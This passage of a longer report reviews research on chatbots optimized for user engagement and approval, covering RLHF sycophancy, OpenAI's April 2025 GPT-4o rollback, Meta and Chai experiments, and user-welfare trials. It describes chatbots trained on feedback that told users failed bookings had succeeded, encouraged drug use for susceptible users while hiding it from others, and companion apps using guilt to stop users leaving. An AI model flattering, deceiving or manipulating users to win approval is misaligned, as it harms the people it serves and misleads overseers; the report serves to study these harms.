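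In one study's experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and the models' behavior drifted in every configuration. The study proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. A developer would want to apply the penalty only when the user is wrong, which isn't always easy to know.

Raters seem to favor agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of existing ratings in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In a study that Platformer describes, chatbot users also gave higher ratings to answers that endorsed their behavior.

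### Thumbs, live tests and product features

Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions instead of hired raters' judgments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that this feedback costs companies nothing and suits their commercial interest in usage. It also carries an extra risk, because users reveal a good deal about themselves as they chat, and training can favor different answers for different people. With hired raters, a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

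A company can optimize a chatbot for engagement through live A/B tests, even if it ignored engagement in training. In these tests, it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Suppose five versions do equally well on tests of accuracy, but one brings 41 percent of its users back the next day and the others each bring back 40 percent. If the company keeps the version with the higher return rate, and chooses the same way at every update, it is optimizing for return visits.

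Product features can add to the effects of training. Memory saves people from explaining their situation again, but it also makes it harder to switch to a rival chatbot that knows nothing about them. Reminders can bring users back, as a broker's alerts do, and a follow-up question at the end of an answer invites another message. All of these features can be useful, and a question may be the only way to find out what someone needs. But OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

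### Chai's experiment with longer chats

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, describes an early experiment whose stated aim was to make a chatbot more engaging. Instead of ratings, the researchers used the behavior of people on Chai's app, who talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They counted a reply as engaging if the user kept chatting after it, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different reply.

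They trained small reward models on these labels but left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one to send. Even this light selection can greatly change a chatbot's manner. If a fifth of the candle seller's possible answers were flattering and the reward model always preferred flattery, choosing from four would produce a flattering answer 59 percent of the time.

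For thirty days, Irvine and colleagues compared new users who had three different reward models with new users who had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users asked to redo | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

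These changes are relative to the group without a reward model, so a 30 percent rise would take retention from 10 percent of users to 13 percent. Other versions lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent.

The reward model that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least. The reason is unclear, since all three models reduced requests for a new reply by about the same amount. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict among users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Users who had the longest conversations returned for fewer conversations, although this was only a correlation. A company therefore has to decide which kind of engagement it wants, and that choice affects how its chatbot develops.

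Chai measured retention but didn't train on it, because each result required keeping the same users on the same version for weeks. Chai assigned users at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that selecting replies can raise engagement. Chai didn't measure whether the users were better off.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a chatbot might learn if it were trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make answers that earned a thumbs-up more likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

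The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist. In the second, they asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. In the third, they wanted advice about doing something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

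In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The other 98 percent rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and give everyone else appropriate answers, because this won approval from both groups. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98 percent.

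In the main version, the users' background descriptions contained clues about who was gullible. The result held without those clues, as long as the chatbot had others.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

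Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones. The researchers wrote the rules for how susceptible users gave feedback, and a company would normally combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other rewards. But the experiment does show that this training method can lead a chatbot to treat a small group of users differently, if such a group exists and the chatbot can recognize it.

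### Hearts at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested approval training on real users of Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict when a user would mark a reply with a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The heart reward had no weight in one version of the chatbot, a small weight in a second and three times that weight in a third. They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts in each group.

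The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the large one by 28 percent. The replies became noticeably more positive and bubbly. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

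Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. If the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 percent rise adds roughly three hearts per 10,000 replies. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 percent. Meta's result is good evidence that training can increase visible approval, but it provides almost no evidence about return visits.

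Han and colleagues recommend the smaller weight as a reasonable balance. Their results are much milder than those of Williams and colleagues, as one would expect when other rewards limit the optimization for approval. A rise in the average number of hearts can't show whether a susceptible minority was treated differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at a large company began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI itself said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*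 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the failure, attributed it to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test with the thumbs reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed.

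The company had several chances to notice the problem before release. The table combines its second account with the reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some thought its behavior felt slightly off |
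| Test for sycophancy | Not yet part of the launch process |

The finding about daily return comes from four employees. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. If the employees are right, engagement influenced the update twice, first through the reward based on thumbs ratings in training and again when the company chose among the finished candidates.

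Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Either way, some staff had doubts, and OpenAI released the update because users in the test liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

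Complaints began immediately. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with personality or honesty, even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic, a rival, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

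The rollback didn't solve the whole problem. The restored version dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor. In August 2025 the company switched its default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions.

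Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The memo shows that daily return was still a target six months after the company had to withdraw a version that did well on that measure. It doesn't show that anyone trained a model toward the target, since a company can also pursue it with better features or more advertising.

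### What OpenAI says it optimizes

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. On the same day, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, which could reduce engagement. But the statement also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

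OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its most detailed statement of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but it shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. The Spec also explains how the model should use memories of past conversations to understand what people want.

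*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. This resembles the second test of whether a design is against user interests, which is what people would accept if they saw the effect plainly. The Spec also forbids the model to treat its guess about a user's considered view as the user's decision. In the candle example, the model should raise the problem of the 400 candles and then leave the choice to the seller.

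Mowshowitz regards the new Spec as similar in substance to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The earlier Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but it didn't prevent the update from being sycophantic, because the rewards and launch tests favored it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current version either.

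### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the Spec and compare it with how ChatGPT behaves. A researcher can describe the same bad plan to the chatbot a thousand times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a stranger's, and count how often it approves in each case. Researchers can also count how many replies end with a question and check whether break reminders appear.

Outsiders can't see how much weight each reward had in training, what the company measured in its A/B tests, or which versions lost. Two companies could publish the same rules while one chose its models by accuracy and the other by how many users came back each day. Meta's researchers revealed more than most by publishing their reward weights, but they didn't publish the actual rates of heart reactions. Most of what outsiders know about return visits in OpenAI's tests comes from employees who spoke to reporters.

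Testing behavior from outside has limits too. When Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot with 2 percent of users susceptible, its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Catching the problem required examining conversations like those it had trained on, which normally only the company has. A random sample of users would also contain few of the people affected. If 2 percent of real users were susceptible, an outside auditor testing 100 realistic user profiles would have a 13 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

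An auditor with access to the company's records could do much better. The most useful records would be the list of reward signals with their weights, and the A/B test results for every candidate in an update, including those the company rejected.

### Who pays for one more message

A chatbot company's reasons to want engagement depend on how it charges. The company pays for the computing behind each reply, so extra messages can lose money. The table shows an invented example in which a user sends 100 more messages a month and each reply costs the company one cent.

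| Business model | Direct income | Computing cost | Direct profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee of 2 cents a message | $2.00 | $1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Advertising worth 1.5 cents a message | $1.50 | $1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Flat monthly subscription | $0 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Companion app with a subscription and a $1 extra bought every 50 messages | $2.00 | $1.00 | +$1.00 |

Usage fees tie income to activity most directly, much as payment for order flow does for a broker. But customers see the bill, and they are often businesses that want a task done in as few messages as possible. They would soon notice the extra cost if a chatbot dragged out the work.

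A chatbot funded by ads is closer to the free trading app. The user pays nothing for another message, and the company gets another chance to show an ad. The company therefore has a direct reason to lengthen conversations, as long as an ad earns more than a reply costs. It may also want to steer them toward subjects that advertisers pay well for.

With a flat subscription, the company loses money on each extra message and gains only if the customer renews. If 100 messages cost the company $1, they pay for themselves by raising the chance of a $20 monthly renewal by 5 percentage points. The company would like customers to value the service highly but use it sparingly, so it has less reason to encourage long chats but still has a strong reason to pursue return visits, attachment and approval. A company that offers a free version to win subscribers has the same incentives.

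Companion apps have the strongest reason to encourage attachment, because they sell the relationship. Replika, which lets people create AI friends, began charging for erotic messages while it was using OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that distressed users then wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. An app can charge more for something people feel unable to give up, whether or not it helps them.

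These categories overlap. A companion app may charge its users a monthly subscription while paying the company that supplies its model a usage fee for each message.

### The companies' defense of retention

OpenAI responds that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will come back and eventually subscribe, while people who get empty praise will leave. Chai's results give this argument some support. The reward model that avoided unwanted replies improved retention more than the one that prolonged conversations, so a company that wants users to return next month has less reason to keep them talking today. The reaction to the GPT-4o update also supports the argument, since users complained within days and OpenAI withdrew the update.

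However, the users who complained may not have been typical. In the A/B test, people given the sycophantic version came back more often. They might have tired of it after a few months, but OpenAI withdrew it too soon for anyone to find out. Some users were still loyal to GPT-4o when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model every day, and many protested. Their loyalty could mean that it helped them or that they had come to depend on it, and retention figures can't separate the two. Platformer argues that OpenAI will keep trying to make everyone rely on its products more, even while it reduces emotional dependence among distressed users.

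The defense also assumes that companies can optimize for the long term, but this is technically difficult. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are, and Irvine and colleagues needed thirty days to measure it once. Training needs a score for each answer within seconds, so developers use quick signals instead, such as thumbs, hearts and continued chats. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. To do that for the candle seller, it would have to ask again months later, when the seller knows whether the candles sold.

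## What engagement-seeking chatbots do to their users

Neither Chai nor Meta measured whether chatbots tuned to users' reactions left those users better off. Academic researchers can measure loneliness, judgment or depression, but they can't choose what a commercial chatbot is trained to maximize. Most of them therefore vary a behavior such as flattery, warmth or a plea to stay, and assume that optimizing for engagement would produce it.

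### One conversation about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The study gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others about 3,000 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did.

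The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. A third test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the statement in 47 percent of the replies that clearly took a side, typically about 1,400 per model. If the other replies were neutral, each model endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements.

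Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the endorsing version changed their answers compared with the critical one.

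| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair the conflict fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply changed people's judgments. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after the critical version, compared with 50 percent after the endorsing one.

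Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing version's replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A company that compares versions by ratings or return visits would therefore tend to keep the endorsing one, even though it made people less willing to apologize.

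The experiments varied flattery but didn't test whether optimizing for engagement produces it. The evidence for that comes from elsewhere, such as the training studies and the GPT-4o update. Participants said they would return, but each experiment involved only a single exchange, so it can't show whether they would have come back, grown tired of the praise, or apologized a week later after talking to a friend.

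The comparison may also overstate the harm of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of the user. Some of the difference could come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologize would not have helped them.

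### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of studies, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and followed people for longer. A second model stripped approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the effect in the *Science* experiments, although the two teams asked different questions.

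In the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that uncritical support could do harm.

People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 percent of the time. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

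These users did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, or become less humble about their own opinions. Their mood and general well-being did not differ from those of the other chatbot groups. The researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the trial began, so the fall in satisfaction needs to be replicated. Satisfaction fell most where the chatbot came closest to making people feel as understood as their friends did, so the researchers think the chatbot raised people's expectations.

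In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality would therefore not protect most of them from flattery. As in the Science study, the researchers set the level of flattery by instructing the models and did not train any model for engagement.

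### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to showing what an engagement optimizer would choose. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a Meta model that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user: joking, claiming feelings, sharing "personal" details and showing interest in the person. By adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths (λ), they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal (λ = −1) to intensely friendly (λ = +1).

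They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
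| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth as the novelty wore off. A developer that relied on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much people keep enjoying a friendly chatbot. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

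A moderate dose, λ = 0.5, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. A company that tested these five versions and kept the most engaging one would also have kept the one that people found hardest to leave. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and models had been getting friendlier each year since 2023. The trend doesn't show why, since companies may just think a friendly assistant is better.

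Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that giving people a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one raised the share who showed this pattern from about 21 to 25 percent, or one more person in every 23. The pattern was already common among people with a cold chatbot, so friendliness can't explain most cases. It is also only a combination of two trends in a month of ratings, and someone who grew a little bored with the chatbot and a little sorry that the study was ending would fit it without being clinically dependent.

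The finding on health is more solid. Friendliness made people more attached but had no measurable effect on their emotional health, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. But participants assigned to personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

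### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran. The researchers asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

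People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they scored at the start. This is the trial's most alarming result, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have turned to it because they had become lonelier.

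The randomized part of the trial is less alarming. People used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But at a given amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text.

However, comparing people who used the chatbot the same amount has the same weakness as adjusting for CFD use in the British trading accounts. If the engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking longer, the comparison leaves out that harm. Loneliness and time with other people both fell a little on average over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

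A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found a similar connection between use and well-being. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. At the second survey, the users most involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

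The connection was weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through their continued use. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. People may have turned to a chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, which did assign people at random, flattery had no effect on time spent with others.

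Frequent use sometimes goes with better results. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. People who used it on more days, or for more minutes, were functioning slightly better after four weeks, though use explained no more than about 2 percent of the variation. The number of messages they sent made no difference.

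None of these studies varied engagement optimization, except that OpenAI's engaging voice was designed to draw people in. The opposite results for ChatGPT and Ash may reflect differences between the products or their users. We would also expect these results if lonely people talk to ChatGPT more and people who are recovering keep up with their exercises. In that case, how people were doing would affect their use, rather than the reverse.

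### What a companion replies to "goodbye"

Companion apps are easier to study in one respect, because some of their replies have no obvious purpose except to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which signals that they are about to leave. Farewells appeared in 11 to 23 percent of conversations in three sets of records, and more often in long conversations.

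In the study, GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and ended every conversation with a farewell. On five of the apps, 37 percent of replies to the farewell used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness and is run as a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics.

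The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes and had to say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
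| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper describes the largest increase as fourteenfold, but it amounts to less than a minute and a half. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Among people who replied at least once more, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite. A company that judged its app by time spent would count all of this extra engagement as success.

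In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others. This is some evidence that users would reject the influence once they saw it, the second test of whether a design is against their interests. Needy and coercive replies provoked the strongest reaction. Hints that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest and annoyed few of them, so a company that optimized for long-term retention might drop the needy and coercive replies but keep the hints.

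These experiments varied an engagement tactic directly and measured its effect on use, but they did not measure loneliness, lost sleep or any other lasting effect on welfare. The audit also can't show that the companies wanted these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might beg a user to stay without any training for engagement, although a company could train it not to.

### Daily rewards and worried messages

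Some engagement features are in the app around the conversation rather than in the conversation itself. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), researchers signed up to five widely used companion apps in November 2025, worked through every screen, bought a subscription and recorded what the apps did when left unused for 4 and 25 hours. They found many features copied from games.

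| Feature | Apps that had it |
|---|---|
| In-app currency for opening the app each day | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| Levels that track the "relationship" with a character | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| In-app currency for switching on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
| Leaderboard of users | Linky |
| Slot-machine games and random card draws | Linky |
| Prompts to come back regularly | All five, including HiWaifu and Nomi |

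Some of these features use the simulated relationship. An app may send a message in which the character says it is worried about the user's absence, and higher levels can unlock more "intimacy" with a character. Replika's companion keeps a diary of its supposed activities while the user is away. When a researcher told Nomi's companion about plans to delete the app, it asked the researcher not to go and said it valued their friendship. Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting it also saw an offer to pay.

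The audit is good evidence that the apps' designers seek engagement, since a reward for opening an app every day has little other use. But Rauh and colleagues examined the apps, not their users, and did not test whether the features increased use or harmed anyone. Points and badges increased trading in experiments, but none of these studies randomly removed a daily reward from a companion app and measured the effect on people's use, spending or sleep.

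### When chatbots help

Chatbots built for therapy have a better record. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomized trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They reduced symptoms of depression by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a book, ordinary care or a waiting list, but had no detectable effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from a prepared set, so the result applies only loosely to products like ChatGPT.

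In a smaller trial, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. On the main depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved by nearly half a standard deviation more than the untreated group, and neither chatbot was clearly better than the other. The differences on a second depression scale, and on anxiety and well-being, were not statistically significant.

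This is encouraging, because ChatGPT is a commercial product whose maker tracks return visits. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who expect help often report feeling better. Only 39 percent of the therapy group and 62 percent of the ChatGPT group finished all nine sessions. The trial also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so it provides little evidence about people with more serious illness.

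A chatbot can help people without bringing them back. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people who had been through a breakup had one session with a chatbot that helped them reconsider their beliefs about it. The paper reports a sustained reduction in distress compared with people who only answered surveys. A company that judges its products by return visits would see one that works in a single session as a failure.

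Engagement can also rise without a measurable benefit to health. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports another randomized trial, in which a generative AI tool got people to do more therapy exercises than digital workbooks did. The trial measured symptoms directly, and after six weeks they had improved no more with the AI tool than with the workbooks, even though the extra engagement was with something meant to help.

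Everyday advice from chatbots may have little effect on well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but felt no better afterward. Apart from the comparison with workbooks, these results concern whether chatbots help at all. They can't show whether a chatbot tuned for engagement would help less than a neutral one.

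### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company might also use an engaging chatbot to influence what people believe. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 American voters. The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and the other usual features, and paid people to use it for a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

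The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points.

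One reason for the difference is that people rarely gave the covert chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. But people whose earlier conversations offered more chances were no more persuaded than the rest, so passing remarks also seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

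The experiment varied persuasion rather than engagement optimization, and the two goals conflicted. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot found it slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. Velez and colleagues also used a reward model to approximate users' preferences, and it scored openly persuasive replies lower than covertly persuasive ones. A company that trained its chatbot on user approval would therefore discourage it from arguing with users.

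This result is reassuring about chatbots that push a company's opinions, but less so about flattery, because the covert chatbot always argued against what the user already thought. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users, and they like it better for that. The study also tested only one issue and one cautious set of instructions. Participants knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it.

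### Lawsuits and rare harms

The most serious claims about chatbots concern a small number of people. Rauh and colleagues cite reports that a Character.AI chatbot played a key role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, that Chai's chatbot encouraged a man to end his life, and that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old detailed instructions for suicide. They also cite a report that ChatGPT reinforced delusions that contributed to suicide and murder.

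Kirk and colleagues note that concerns about chatbots putting continued engagement ahead of safety led to lawsuits after the deaths of young users. The claims in such lawsuits are one side's allegations.

Even a well-documented case can't show how often such harm occurs, or whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot. But the trials can't rule out rare, serious harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,028 participants, like the one on friendly chatbots, would have only an 18 percent chance of including even one such user, and its average results would look the same as if the chatbot were harmless. The same rate would mean more than 80,000 people seriously harmed among the more than 800 million who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

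To blame engagement optimization for a death, a plaintiff would have to show that the chatbot's replies contributed to the death and that the company's pursuit of engagement led to those replies. Conversation logs can help with the first. Proving the second depends on training rewards and A/B test results, which companies seldom publish but a court can order them to produce.

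## Which trading-app findings carry over to chatbots

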